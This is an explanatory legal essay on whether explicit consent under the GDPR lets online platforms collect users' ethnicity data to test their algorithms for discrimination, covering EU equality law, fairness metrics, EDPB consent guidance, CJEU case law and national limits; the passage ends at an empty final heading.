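# Explicit consent under the GDPR as a basis for collecting ethnicity data to detect algorithmic discrimination

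## Why a platform would need to know its users' ethnicity

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on personal data. Article 9 prohibits processing data that reveal a person's racial or ethnic origin unless an exception applies. One exception is explicit consent, where a person expressly agrees to an organisation processing such data for one or more specified purposes.

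Online platforms such as job sites, rental sites, marketplaces and dating apps use algorithms to choose which people and offers their users see. These algorithms can disadvantage an ethnic group without anyone intending it. Bias detection means measuring whether an algorithm's outcomes or errors differ between groups. To do this, the platform, or someone working with it, has to know which users belong to which group.

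### How an algorithm without an ethnicity field can disadvantage a group

A proxy is a feature, such as a postcode or surname, that correlates with ethnicity and can stand in for it. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2022) gives a hypothetical example. An electricity company studies five years of unpaid bills. Among customers who drive a certain model of car, live in a certain postcode area and were born between 1981 and 1987, 5% disappeared with debts averaging €1,000. The company asks everyone who fits that description for a €1,000 deposit and their neighbours for €100. It does not know that 90% of the people who fit the description have dark skin, while 95% of the neighbours are white.

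The company's records contain no ethnicity field, but a model trained on them can still produce different results for different ethnic groups. Deleting the field from records that have one does not reliably prevent this either. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) explains that if the outcome a model predicts is unevenly spread between groups, any sufficiently accurate model will reproduce that unevenness, and it can do so through other features that correlate with group membership. Postcode alone may be enough in a city with ethnically segregated neighbourhoods.

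How well other features predict ethnicity varies considerably between datasets. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, trained a separate model to predict the protected characteristic from the other features in a dataset. They measured the probability that the model ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For ethnicity, the score was 0.98 in a dataset on violent crime rates, but only 0.69 in one on reoffending and 0.68 in one on employment.

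They also simulated past unfair decisions by relabelling 20% of the high-earning women in income training data as low earners. They then trained a model without the gender field and compared the share of real high earners it recognised among men and among women. The gap grew from 8 to 21 percentage points. In the employment data, where the other features carried little information about ethnicity, the equivalent relabelling left the gap between ethnic groups at 5 points. Deleting the field protects people only to the extent that the remaining data doesn't reveal the same information, and the names, addresses, photos and browsing behaviour that a platform holds probably do reveal it.

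From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch Executive Agency for Education (DUO) used a rule without machine learning to score students on the risk that they were wrongly receiving a grant for living away from their parents. The rule was based on type of education, age, and distance to the parents' address. In *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) grouped the students of 2014 into clusters by those features. In one cluster, the rule had marked 50% of students as high risk, and an estimated 41% of the students in it had a non-European migration background. In another, the figures were 3% and 10%. The rule scored more than 350,000 students, and the unequal treatment went unnoticed for over ten years. In 2024, the Dutch government apologised for indirect discrimination and announced €61 million in compensation.

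Deleting the proxies too would often remove information that is legitimately relevant to the decision. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) makes this point, and a postcode or a credit history, for example, may help a bank predict repayment as well as reveal something about ethnicity. A platform also has to find the proxies before it can remove them. The test that Sharma (2026) proposes in *Now You See Me Now You Don't* looks for any range of a feature's values in which members of a group are unusually concentrated, and nobody can run it without knowing, or at least estimating, who the members are. Some features are proxies only in combination, as with the car, the postcode and the birth year.

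### Direct and indirect discrimination

The main EU law on ethnic discrimination is the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000), usually called the Race Equality Directive. It binds both public bodies and private companies, and covers access to work (including selection criteria and recruitment conditions), pay, education, social protection, and goods and services available to the public, including housing. Job and rental sites fairly clearly fall within that range. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which applies Dutch law based largely on the EU directives, has extended the idea of access to a service to the matching algorithm of the dating app Breeze.

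The directive distinguishes two forms of discrimination:

- **Direct discrimination** is treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation on grounds of racial or ethnic origin. An employer that refuses applicants of a certain ethnicity discriminates directly.
- **Indirect discrimination** is applying a neutral-looking rule or practice that puts people of a racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage compared with others, unless the rule has an objective justification. For that it needs a legitimate aim, and the means have to be appropriate and necessary.

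The difference matters because an organisation can rarely justify direct discrimination. An algorithm can discriminate directly even if it has no ethnicity field. Weerts and colleagues explain that the Court of Justice of the European Union treats a criterion that is "inextricably linked" to a protected characteristic as if it were the characteristic, so a decision based on pregnancy is direct discrimination on grounds of sex. Direct discrimination does not require intent. But a postcode is seldom that closely tied to one ethnic group, and Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius expect accidental discrimination by proxy to count as indirect in most cases.

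Indirect discrimination concerns effects on groups, so statistics are a natural way to show it, and the directive permits national rules that allow statistical evidence. Once a claimant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the burden of proof shifts to the organisation, which must prove that it did not breach the principle of equal treatment. A platform that has never measured its results by ethnic group would have very little evidence to offer.

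*Prohibition of discrimination* (2025), a Court of Justice of the European Union press release on a judgment about Danish public housing, describes ethnic origin as a combination of factors such as nationality, religion, language, culture and background. Neither nationality nor country of birth is enough on its own to place a person in an ethnic group, so a platform that already stores its users' nationality still lacks the information it needs to detect ethnic discrimination. The Court also held that the disadvantage need not fall on only one ethnic origin, so it is reasonable to compare a majority with several minorities taken together.

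### What a bias test computes

A hypothetical platform has 10,000 users, of whom 8,000 belong to the ethnic majority and 2,000 to minorities. Its ranking system places 1,600 of the majority users (20%) and 200 of the minority users (10%) at the top of the page.

Demographic parity is the requirement that the favoured share be the same in each group. Written as a difference, the measure is

P(favoured | majority) − P(favoured | minority) = 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10,

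where the bar means "given membership of". Parity would give zero. Here the gap is 10 percentage points, and a majority user is twice as likely as a minority user to get a favoured place.

Without the group labels, the platform can still count 1,800 favoured users out of 10,000, or 18%, but it cannot tell how the rate differs between groups. Both groups might stand at 18%, or the minority might be ahead, with 26% against 16%. Even if the platform estimates from a census that 2,000 of its users belong to minorities, it has only one equation, 8,000m + 2,000n = 1,800, for two unknowns, the majority's rate m and the minority's rate n. The minority's rate could lie anywhere from 0% to 90%. Only information that links outcomes to group membership would narrow that range; more users or better software would not. Measures that compare error rates instead of favoured places also require this information.

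Demographic parity is easy to calculate, but a gap between groups does not by itself prove unlawful discrimination. *Mitigating Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps* (de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2024) reports two common objections to the measure, namely that enforcing it can make an algorithm's suggestions worse for everyone and that groups do not always have equal claims to what the algorithm distributes. If banks may lend according to income, and incomes differ between groups, then equal average mortgages are the wrong standard. For a dating app, the paper suggests comparing people with the same level of activity, since the app has no reason to keep showing someone who has stopped using it.

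That comparison is an example of conditional demographic parity, which requires that the same share of each group get the favourable outcome among people who are alike in some chosen respect. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020) proposes a measure of this kind as the minimum standard for statistical evidence in European discrimination cases about automated systems.

The choice of respect carries a great deal of weight. Here are two different ways in which the invented platform could have arrived at exactly the same 20% and 10%:

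| Explanation | Users compared | Majority: favoured / all | Minority: favoured / all | Rate in each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | Active | 1,500 / 6,000 | 125 / 500 | 25% |
| Activity | Less active | 100 / 2,000 | 75 / 1,500 | 5% |
| District | District A | 300 / 3,000 | 200 / 2,000 | 10% |
| District | District B | 1,300 / 5,000 | no minority users | 26% |

If activity explains the disadvantage, equally active users do equally well whatever their ethnicity. Conditional demographic parity then holds, which could help the platform justify the disadvantage, although minority users may have become less active because the ranking hid them. If district explains it, conditional parity also holds, but district is a proxy for ethnicity, so comparing people within a district hides the disadvantage. The formula cannot determine whether a difference between groups is a legitimate reason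 for different treatment, which is a legal judgment.

Adding conditions also has a practical limit, because each one splits the users into smaller groups, and de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius warn that statistical tests soon become very weak. Dividing the example's 500 active minority users evenly over ten income bands leaves 50 in each.

### Why guessing is a poor substitute

A platform that estimates its users' ethnicity from data it already has may miss discrimination. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves with counterexamples that an algorithm can look fair when judged by estimated ethnicity but be unfair when judged by actual ethnicity. Sharma notes that lenders in the United States rarely observe their customers' race and usually estimate it, often from surname and address.

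On the invented platform, for example, 3,000 of the 5,000 users in district A belong to the majority, as do all users in district B. A program that assigns each person to the most likely group for their district labels all 10,000 users "majority". With no users labelled as minority, it detects no gap, although minority users get favoured places half as often as majority users.

In practice, estimates of ethnicity use more information than a person's district and make less crude errors, but those errors do not simply average out. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026), which examines tests under emerging American insurance rules, concludes that using estimated race can hide a real disparity or produce a false one.

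Another option is to search for suspicious patterns without any ethnicity data. The tool that produced the clusters in the DUO case does this by finding sets of people whom an algorithm treats differently from the rest. Holstege and colleagues present it as a starting point for human experts, who still have to work out whether a cluster is related to a protected group. In their own study, they answered this using aggregated figures on students' origins from Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office. The auditors never saw any individual student's background, but the statistics office had to hold that data.

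### The ban on the data that the test needs

Article 9(1) of the GDPR prohibits the processing of personal data "revealing racial or ethnic origin". The ban also covers data on health, religion, political opinions, sexual orientation and a few other matters. Lawyers call all of these special-category data. Processing includes collecting, storing and analysing, so the ban applies as soon as a platform records a user's answer to a question about ethnicity. It binds the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, which here is usually the platform. Estimating a user's ethnicity instead of asking is no obvious way around the ban, because the estimate is meant to reveal the information that Article 9 protects.

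So equality law holds a platform responsible for a disadvantage it can measure only with data that the GDPR, in principle, bans it from processing. There are good reasons for the ban. Zuiderveen Borgesius and van Bekkum, in *The AI Act's debiasing exception to the GDPR*, acknowledge that merely storing sensitive data threatens privacy and can lead to further stigmatisation, and that organisations could abuse permission to collect it. They also observe that none of the GDPR's own exceptions is for removing bias from AI systems.

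Article 9(2) lists ten exceptions, most of them irrelevant to testing for bias, such as the one for medical emergencies in which the patient cannot consent. *Sensitive data, AI discrimination and the GDPR* (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025) divides the exceptions into two types, consent and "Union or member state law". A platform can rely on the second type only if a legislature has passed a law that allows it. Possible grounds include substantial public interest and statistical research, and the law must be proportionate and contain safeguards for the people concerned. Article 4a of the AI Act, the EU's regulation on artificial intelligence, has provided such a basis for detecting and correcting bias since July 2026, under strict conditions.

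Explicit consent under Article 9(2)(a) requires no special legislation. The platform asks users for permission to process their ethnicity data, and each user decides, except where EU or national law provides that consent cannot lift the ban on processing such data.

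## What the GDPR requires of explicit consent

Article 4(11) of the GDPR defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes, made through a statement or a clear affirmative action. Under Article 9(2)(a), consent to processing ethnicity data must also be explicit. Article 7 adds rules on presenting requests for consent, proving consent and withdrawing it.

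The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities that enforce the GDPR, explains these conditions in *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020). The guidelines do not bind courts, but they are a good guide to how a regulator will judge a platform's request. The EDPB's short summary, *Consent under GDPR* (2026), stresses that all the conditions must be met. If one is not, the consent is invalid and the platform has no right to use the answers.

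Free choice is probably the hardest condition to meet. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius's *Using sensitive data to prevent AI discrimination* points out that job seekers might feel they have to agree. The other conditions depend mostly on how the platform words and designs its request. The European Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR, but they were still going through the legislative procedure in mid-2026, according to ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* (2026).

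### Specific

Before asking users for their ethnicity, the platform has to decide on a purpose and state it precisely, because users can't tell from the question alone what will happen to their answer. The EDPB gives "improving users' experience" and "future research" as examples of purposes that are usually too vague. "Making our platform fairer" is similarly vague, since it could mean testing a search ranking, retraining it, publishing diversity figures or favouring some users. "Checking whether our search ranking puts people of some ethnic origins at a disadvantage" is much clearer.

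Each purpose needs a separate opt-in. In one of the EDPB's examples, consent is invalid because a retailer uses a single request to ask customers whether it may send them marketing emails and share their details with other companies in its group. But one consent may cover several operations that serve the same purpose, so a platform doesn't need to ask separately about storing an answer, linking it to search results and calculating the gap between groups.

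It is less clear whether bias detection and bias correction are one purpose or two. Some users may be willing to let a platform use their answers to test for bias but not to train a model, so a separate consent box for each use is safer.

A platform may also need new consent if it changes its plans after users have agreed. The EDPB describes a cable TV network that has its subscribers' consent to recommend films based on their viewing habits. If it later wants to let other companies use the same data to target advertising at them, it needs new consent. A job site with consent to test its search ranking would likewise have to ask again before using the answers to study how it prices premium accounts.

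Consent also stops being valid if the processing operations "change or evolve considerably". Platforms often revise their algorithms, and the guidelines do not specify how much revision invalidates consent. If the consent request describes what the algorithm does, such as ordering candidates in search results, consent should at least remain valid after routine updates.

### Informed

The EDPB considers consent informed only if the platform has first told users:

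- who the controller is;
- the purpose of each processing operation for which it wants consent;
- what type of data it will collect and use;
- that they can withdraw their consent;
- about any use of the data for automated decisions under Article 22, where relevant; and
- about the risks of sending the data outside the EU without adequate safeguards, if it plans to do so.

A platform can easily describe the data too narrowly. A bias test links each user's answer about ethnicity to their outcomes, such as how often a candidate appeared near the top of employers' searches. Users need to know about both the answers and the outcomes.

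A software company that only handles the answers on the platform's instructions is a processor under the GDPR, and the consent request need not name it. The platform must still list the company, or its category of recipient, in its wider privacy information. A university research group that decides for itself how to analyse the answers is probably a controller in its own right, and the request must name the group if it wants to rely on the same consent.

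The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) said in *ND v DR* (2024), a case about selling medicines online, that an organisation relying on explicit consent must present the characteristics and purposes of the processing in an "accurate, comprehensive and easily understandable manner". This is hard to do on a phone screen. The EDPB allows layered notices, which let users open further details, but a platform that puts its identity or the purpose of the processing in a deeper layer will struggle to prove that users were informed. Its guidelines also suggest testing the text on a panel of customers and revising it until they understand it. For a question about ethnicity, the panel should presumably include people from the minorities concerned.

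### Unambiguous and explicit

Consent is unambiguous only if the user gives it through a deliberate action. Silence, a pre-ticked box, scrolling and continued use of a website do not count. Accepting the general terms and conditions does not count either, because the EDPB requires a separate action for consent.

For explicit consent, the user must also make an express statement. The EDPB accepts a web page with Yes and No boxes if the text clearly expresses agreement, such as "I, hereby, consent to the processing of my data". It rightly rejects "It is clear to me that my data will be processed", since people can know about something without agreeing to it. An email, an electronic signature or a recorded telephone confirmation can also be enough. Alternatively, the user can reply "I agree" to an email and then click a verification link.

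Answering the ethnicity question may not amount to explicit consent. A user who chooses "Turkish" from a menu deliberately states their origin, but does not state what the platform may do with that information. The EDPB accepts that people can make an express statement by filling in an electronic form, so a sentence directly above the menu might be enough if it explains that by answering, users consent to a particular test. A separate Yes or No question about consent is safer, and it should come before the ethnicity question because the platform needs consent before it records an answer.

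Old profile fields are an even weaker basis. A dating app may have thousands of users who chose to display their ethnicity to other members, but those users made no statement about bias testing.

### What a request could look like

A fictional job site, Example Jobs BV, might show its users the following text on a separate screen:

> Example Jobs BV would like to check whether the system that orders candidates in employers' search results disadvantages people of some ethnic origins. To do this, we would ask for your ethnic origin and link your answer to your positions in search results over the past six months.
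>
> We will not use your answer to rank you, show it to employers or use it for advertising. We will delete it when the check ends on 30 June 2027, or sooner if you withdraw your consent, which you can do at any time on this page. Your account will work the same way whether you choose Yes or No.
>
> ☐ Yes, I consent to Example Jobs BV processing data about my ethnic origin for this check.
>
> ☐ No, I do not consent.

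Only users who choose Yes would see the question about ethnicity. The promises in the second paragraph have to be true, and the site's engineers would need to keep the answers out of the ranking system.

By contrast, the site's terms and conditions might include this sentence: "By creating an account, you agree that we and our partners may use information about you and your background to improve your experience and make our platform fairer." This wording fails to meet the requirements for explicit consent in several ways.

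| Wording | Problem |
|---|---|
| "By creating an account, you agree" | One action covers both the contract and the consent, and the user makes no express statement about ethnicity data. |
| "we and our partners" | Users cannot tell which organisations will rely on their consent. |
| "information about you and your background" | Users may not realise that the site wants to know their ethnic origin, or which other data it will link to the answer. |
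| "to improve your experience and make our platform fairer" | Both purposes are vague, and users cannot accept one and refuse the other. |
| No mention of withdrawal | Users do not learn that they can change their minds. |

### A legal basis under Article 6

Explicit consent lifts the ban in Article 9, but Article 6 requires a legal basis for any processing of personal data. It lists six, including consent, the performance of a contract and legitimate interests. According to activeMind.legal's *Is Art. 9 GDPR an independent legal basis?*, it used to be unclear whether an organisation that met an Article 9 exception also needed an Article 6 basis.

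On 21 December 2023, in case C-667/21, the CJEU held that a medical service for German health insurers needed both an exception under Article 9 and a legal basis under Article 6 to assess whether one of its own employees was fit to work. The employee had sued for damages, arguing that a different medical service should have written the assessment. Hunton's *CJEU Rules on Processing of Sensitive Data and Compensation under the GDPR* summarises the case.

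That case concerned the exception for occupational medicine, so the Court did not rule on consent. But recital 51 in the GDPR's preamble supports the same conclusion, because it applies the general conditions for lawful processing to special-category data without distinguishing between the exceptions.

A platform can satisfy this requirement fairly easily, because consent that meets the stricter standard of Article 9 should also count as consent under Article 6(1)(a), so one request can serve both articles. The data on outcomes need a legal basis too. A job site may already store search positions to run its service, but testing for bias is a further purpose. The simplest solution is to ask for consent to use those data in the same request, as in the example above.

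### Limits on reusing the answers

Under the purpose limitation principle in Article 5(1)(b), an organisation must collect personal data for specified purposes and may not reuse them in ways incompatible with those purposes. This usually leaves some room for new uses close to the original one. But where the organisation relies on consent, the EDPB says that a new purpose requires additional consent, unless another legal basis better fits the situation, because users agreed on the understanding that they were in control.

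Article 26(3) of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online intermediaries, prohibits online platforms from showing users advertisements based on profiling with special-category data. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person, such as their interests. The prohibition has no exception for consent, so a platform that collects ethnicity data to test its ranking cannot also use that data to target advertisements, even with users' additional consent.

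The prohibition covers only advertisements, so users have to rely on the GDPR and equality law if a platform uses their ethnicity to personalise ordinary search results or matches. It generally does not apply to small companies, broadly those with fewer than 50 employees and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million. Its wording also does not seem to prevent a platform from testing whether its advertising system shows job advertisements to fewer minority users, as long as the answers play no part in choosing who sees which advertisements.

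### Data minimisation, impact assessment and proof

The EDPB states that collecting data that are unnecessary for the specified purpose is unlawful even if the person consents. A platform that only wants to compare the majority with all minorities taken together might therefore need to ask only a very coarse question about ethnicity.

There are good reasons to ask for more detail, though. Moerel, a law professor at Tilburg University, sets out the human rights principle of self-identification in *Workplace Discrimination and Equal Opportunity*. Under this principle, people should be able to describe themselves in their own words, give several identities or decline to answer. Moerel also warns that broad categories can hide what happens to a particular group, such as women from one minority. A platform can defend a detailed question if it can explain in advance which comparisons it will make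 with the answers.

Article 35 of the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to pose a high risk to people, and specifically mentions large-scale processing of special-category data. The platform must describe the processing, assess whether it is necessary and proportionate, identify the risks to users and set out measures to reduce them. If a high risk would remain despite those measures, the platform must consult its data protection authority before starting. The GDPR sets no numerical threshold for "large-scale". A job site that asks all of its millions of users about their ethnicity clearly qualifies. A pilot with a few hundred volunteers may not, but an assessment would still be wise because the data are so sensitive.

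The platform must also be able to prove that each user consented. The EDPB suggests keeping information about the session in which the user agreed, documentation of the consent procedure at that time, and a copy of the text on the screen. Pointing out that the website was correctly configured is not enough. But the platform should not use the duty to keep proof as a reason to collect a lot of extra data. A log can record the date a user chose Yes and the version of the text they saw without repeating their ethnicity.

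Competitors, as well as regulators and users, may demand this proof. In *ND v DR*, one German pharmacist sued another for selling medicines on Amazon without making sure that customers could first consent to the processing of their health data. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not prevent national law from allowing competitors to bring such claims under unfair competition law. In some countries, a competitor could therefore sue a platform that asks about ethnicity without obtaining valid explicit consent.

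### Withdrawal and deletion

Under Article 7(3), users can withdraw their consent at any time, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. The EDPB gives the example of a music festival whose customers consent to marketing with one click but can withdraw only by phoning a call centre on working days between 8am and 5pm. This breaches the GDPR even though the call is free. A platform that asks for ethnicity in its app must let users withdraw consent in the app.

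Withdrawing consent does not make earlier processing unlawful, but the platform must then stop using the answer, and must delete it unless another legal basis justifies keeping it. Users do not need to request deletion separately. The platform can keep other account data, such as an employment history it needs to provide its service.

Withdrawing consent usually does not affect a bias test that the platform has already finished because, as Moerel explains, nobody can trace an individual in the answers once an organisation has combined them into aggregate figures. This is true of a table comparing thousands of users, but less certain for a table with a row for three people in one small town. The effect of withdrawal on a model trained on the answers is harder to determine.

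The EDPB rules out silently switching to a different legal basis to keep users' answers after they withdraw consent. It considers it fundamentally unfair to tell people that processing depends on their consent while actually relying on something else. This matters more now that Article 4a of the AI Act offers a route without consent for some bias tests, and a platform should decide which route it is taking before it asks the first user.

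### National laws that limit consent

Article 9(2)(a) lets the EU and its Member States rule out consent. In a guest post for the blog of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, Moerel wrote that Member States had not done so and that explicit consent was therefore available throughout the EU for collecting diversity data. The post dates from before June 2023 and gives only Moerel's own view. It was about employers, but its claim about national law would be just as useful to platforms if correct.

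Article 9(2)(a) of the GDPR allows member states to prevent consent from lifting the ban on processing special category data. Article 9(1) of Spain's Organic Law 3/2018 expressly refers to this power (BOE, 2018). Under that article, if the main purpose of processing is to identify a person's racial or ethnic origin, "the consent of the data subject alone will not be sufficient" to lift the ban (translation from Puente Escobar and González Vera, 2025, in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*). The same rule covers ideology, trade union membership, religion, beliefs and sexual orientation.

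In the country report on Spain that accompanies Moerel's post, the lawyer Laura Castillo acknowledges this rule but sees an argument for relying on consent. The Spanish legislature adopted the rule "to avoid discriminatory situations", so it would be odd to apply it to an organisation that collects the data to promote diversity. One could add that the main purpose of a bias test is to measure an algorithm, and identifying people's ethnicity is only a means to that end.

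But the immediate purpose of asking users for their ethnicity is to identify it, and the rule has no exception for good intentions. The next paragraph of the Spanish law leaves the other exceptions in Article 9(2) available, which suggests that the legislature wanted organisations to find a stronger basis than consent. Castillo wrote that nobody had yet tested the argument for consent in Spain. A platform that relied on it there would take a considerable risk.

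France limits ethnic statistics through its constitution. Article 1 guarantees equality before the law without distinction of origin, race or religion. In the French report accompanying Moerel's post, the lawyers Héléna Delabarre and Sylvain Naillat describe a decision of 15 November 2007 in which the Constitutional Council held that studies measuring diversity cannot be based on people's ethnic or racial origin. The French data protection authority, CNIL, drew practical conclusions from this in a 2012 guide. Organisations should avoid any classification that people could interpret as ethno-racial. They may ask about:

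- the place of birth and nationality at birth of respondents and their parents; and
- if necessary, how respondents identify themselves and how they feel others perceive them.

Answering has to be voluntary, and Delabarre and Naillat think the usual rules on explicit consent apply. French public institutions have carried out several large studies this way. The guide is for employers, but a platform that offered its French users a menu of ethnic groups would face the same constitutional objection, regardless of their consent. It could ask where their parents were born, but a French citizen whose grandparents came from Algeria may well have two parents born in France.

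The reports on Belgium, Germany, Ireland, Italy and the Netherlands all treat explicit consent as available, with various conditions for employers. So Moerel's statement holds for most of the countries in the post, but a platform that operates across the EU cannot assume that one consent screen will work everywhere. The EDPB warns that complying only with the law of the country where a platform has its headquarters may not be enough when national age limits for children's consent differ, and the same difficulty could arise here.

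### Why estimating ethnicity does not avoid the ban

Two CJEU judgments make it very difficult for a platform to avoid these requirements by estimating ethnicity from surnames, addresses or parents' countries of birth.

The first, C-184/20 from 2022, concerned a Lithuanian law that required heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests. An official ethics commission published most of each declaration online, including the name of the person's spouse or partner. Readers could often deduce the person's sexual orientation from that name. The CJEU held that Article 9 covers data that disclose sensitive information indirectly, through comparison or deduction. Inside Privacy's *Special Category Data by Inference* called this a very broad interpretation of the GDPR.

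The judgment fits the wording of Article 9(1) more closely for ethnicity than for sexual orientation. The article bans the processing of data "revealing" ethnic origin and data "concerning" sexual orientation. The Court observed that "reveal" naturally includes indirect disclosure, whereas "concerning" seems to imply a more direct link. It nevertheless rejected the distinction because it wanted the same protection for all the categories.

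The Court went further in *ND v DR*, treating orders for non-prescription medicines from an online pharmacy as health data even though the customers might have been buying them for someone else. It is enough that the medicines are intended for the customer "with a certain degree of probability". The ban applies regardless of whether the information is correct or whether the organisation was trying to obtain it.

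This reasoning applies directly to a program that estimates ethnicity from surnames, even if its estimates are sometimes wrong or the platform uses them for a good purpose. The Digital Services Act takes its definition of special-category data from Article 9(1), so its advertising ban presumably covers estimated ethnicity too.

It remains uncertain whether the surnames themselves are special-category data before anyone analyses them. In Moerel's view, nationality and place of birth are ordinary personal data until someone uses them to predict ethnicity. This rule is workable, and without it nearly every customer database would contain special-category data. But it is hard to reconcile with the Court's statement that the ban does not depend on the organisation's aim.

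On either view, Article 9 would apply to a platform that intends to detect ethnic bias. The platform would need an exception under Article 9(2) to estimate its users' ethnicity, just as it would to ask them. If it relies on consent, it also cannot fill gaps in its data by guessing the ethnicity of users who refused.

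## When users' consent counts as freely given

Users consent freely only if they can refuse, or withdraw consent later, without pressure or disadvantage. A platform therefore has to consider what users would lose by refusing, and what they might reasonably fear losing, as well as how it words its request.

The GDPR has no single test for whether consent is freely given. It depends on the balance of power between the user and the platform, whether access to the service depends on consent, whether users can accept one purpose and refuse another, and what happens to users who refuse. The EDPB adds that any "inappropriate pressure or influence" that prevents people from exercising their free will makes consent invalid. The platform must be able to prove that users consented and that they did so freely.

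### Imbalance of power

Recital 43 of the GDPR states that consent should not provide a legal ground where there is a clear imbalance between a person and the controller, particularly where the controller is a public authority. The EDPB applies the same reasoning to employers, because staff are unlikely to be able to refuse a request without "the fear or real risk of detrimental effects". Because fear is enough, an employer that has no intention of punishing refusal may still fail the test if its staff cannot be sure of that. The EDPB's guidelines cover "current or future employees", which includes job applicants.

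Consent can be freely given despite an imbalance of power. In one of the EDPB's examples, a town council asks residents for their email addresses to send them updates on roadworks. Residents who decline can read the same information on the council's website. In another, an employer asks staff for permission to film part of an office and gives those who decline an equivalent desk elsewhere. In both cases, people can refuse without losing anything they need. But the EDPB accepts consent from employees only in exceptional circumstances, when refusing has "no adverse consequences at all".

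Market power can create an imbalance too. In case C-252/21, *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, Germany's competition authority had objected to Facebook's terms of use. Under those terms, Meta collected data about users from its other services and from other companies' websites and apps, and linked this data to their Facebook accounts. A German court asked whether people can freely consent to data processing by a company that dominates the market for social networks.

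The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on 4 July 2023 that a company's market dominance does not in itself prevent valid consent, but is "an important factor" in deciding whether consent was freely given. Users of a dominant network may be unable to refuse without detriment, and a dominant company can more easily impose conditions that its service doesn't need. The ruling expressly covers explicit consent under Article 9(2)(a) as well as ordinary consent, so it applies to requests for ethnicity data.

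### Making the service depend on consent

Article 7(4) of the GDPR requires anyone assessing whether consent is freely given to take "utmost account" of whether a service is conditional on consent to data processing that the service does not need. The EDPB gives the example of a photo-editing app that people can use only if they agree to share their location for advertising. Their consent is invalid because editing photos doesn't require their location.

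Consent to a compulsory ethnicity question would almost certainly be invalid on a job site or dating app, because the site can rank candidates and the app can suggest matches without knowing anyone's ethnicity. A platform might argue that it needs the data to offer a *fair* service, which is a reasonable argument for testing but a weak one for requiring users to answer. In the Meta case, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that processing is necessary for a contract only if it is "objectively indispensable" to the contract's main purpose. Even if a platform met that standard, Article 9 has no exception for data that a contract requires.

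The platform can offer users a choice between a version of its service that collects the extra data and one that does not, as long as the two are genuinely equivalent. The EDPB does not accept a competitor's service as the alternative, because users' freedom would then depend on what other companies offer, and the platform would have to keep monitoring the market to know whether its users' consent was still valid.

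The Court of Justice of the European Union took a similar view of Facebook. Users must be able to refuse particular data processing operations without giving up the network, so Meta has to offer them an equivalent alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". A fee hardly seems necessary for a bias test. Advertising based on personal data pays for a social network, but the answers to an ethnicity question should bring in no revenue, so a user who refuses costs the platform almost nothing.

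### Separate purposes

Separate opt-ins make consent freer and more specific, because users can accept one purpose and refuse another. Under recital 43, consent is presumed not to be freely given if users cannot agree separately to different processing operations where appropriate.

In the Meta case, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered it appropriate for users to be able to consent separately to the processing of their data from Facebook and their data from elsewhere. It pointed to the scale of the processing, its significant impact on users, and the fact that they could not reasonably expect Facebook to process data about what they did outside the network. A platform that wants to link ethnicity both to its own search results and to users' browsing on other websites should probably ask for separate consent to each, though few bias tests would need the browsing data.

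### No disadvantage for refusing or withdrawing

Recital 42 requires that people can refuse or withdraw consent without detriment. Detriment can be extra costs, intimidation, deception or a worse service. The EDPB describes a lifestyle app that asks for access to a phone's motion sensor, which it does not need in order to work. When a user later withdraws consent, the app works only to a limited extent. The EDPB concludes that the consent was never valid, so the company has to delete all the movement data it collected this way.

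If a job site hid the profiles of users who withdrew their answers about ethnicity, it could have to stop hiding them and could also lose the right to use the answers it had already collected.

A platform may unintentionally disadvantage people who refuse. Suppose a job site stores ethnicity answers in a profile field and ranks complete profiles higher. A user who leaves the field blank then appears lower in the search results. To prevent this, engineers also have to exclude any record of who declined to answer from the ranking system.

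The site could also check how refusing affected users by comparing changes in search position among those who answered, refused or ignored the question. If the three groups fare much the same, the site has some evidence to show a regulator that refusing carried no penalty. It would have to tell users about this check too, since it uses data about their refusals.

### The job applicant who is afraid to refuse

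Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in 2023 that under these rules, obtaining valid consent would in many cases be "close to impossible", in the words of their English summary. The Dutch version of the paper, *De spanning tussen het non-discriminatierecht en het gegevensbeschermingsrecht* (2025), explains the problem with the example of an employer that uses AI to select the best candidates from many application letters.

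An employer may want to know whether its hiring system wrongly rejects people of a certain ethnicity, and consider asking all applicants for consent to collect their ethnicity data. But applicants may think that refusing will reduce their chances of getting the job. Some will therefore consent when they would rather refuse, and the employer cannot tell which ones. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius conclude that an applicant's consent is generally invalid.

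The argument would apply even to an employer that never held a refusal against anyone, as long as applicants had no way of knowing this. A statement such as "your answer will not affect your application" helps, but applicants have to trust the organisation that is about to judge them, and those who suspect it of discriminating have the least reason to do so.

*Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023), a paper about monitoring complex software, also observes that the conditions for processing special-category data should rarely be met in recruitment.

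Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius accept that organisations can sometimes rely on consent, for example when there is no imbalance between the parties. A job applicant is open to pressure because the employer can withhold something the applicant needs. Someone using a free app to find a flatmate is much harder to pressure if the app has plenty of other users and its operator has no reason to care whether this person answers.

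### How far a better procedure can help

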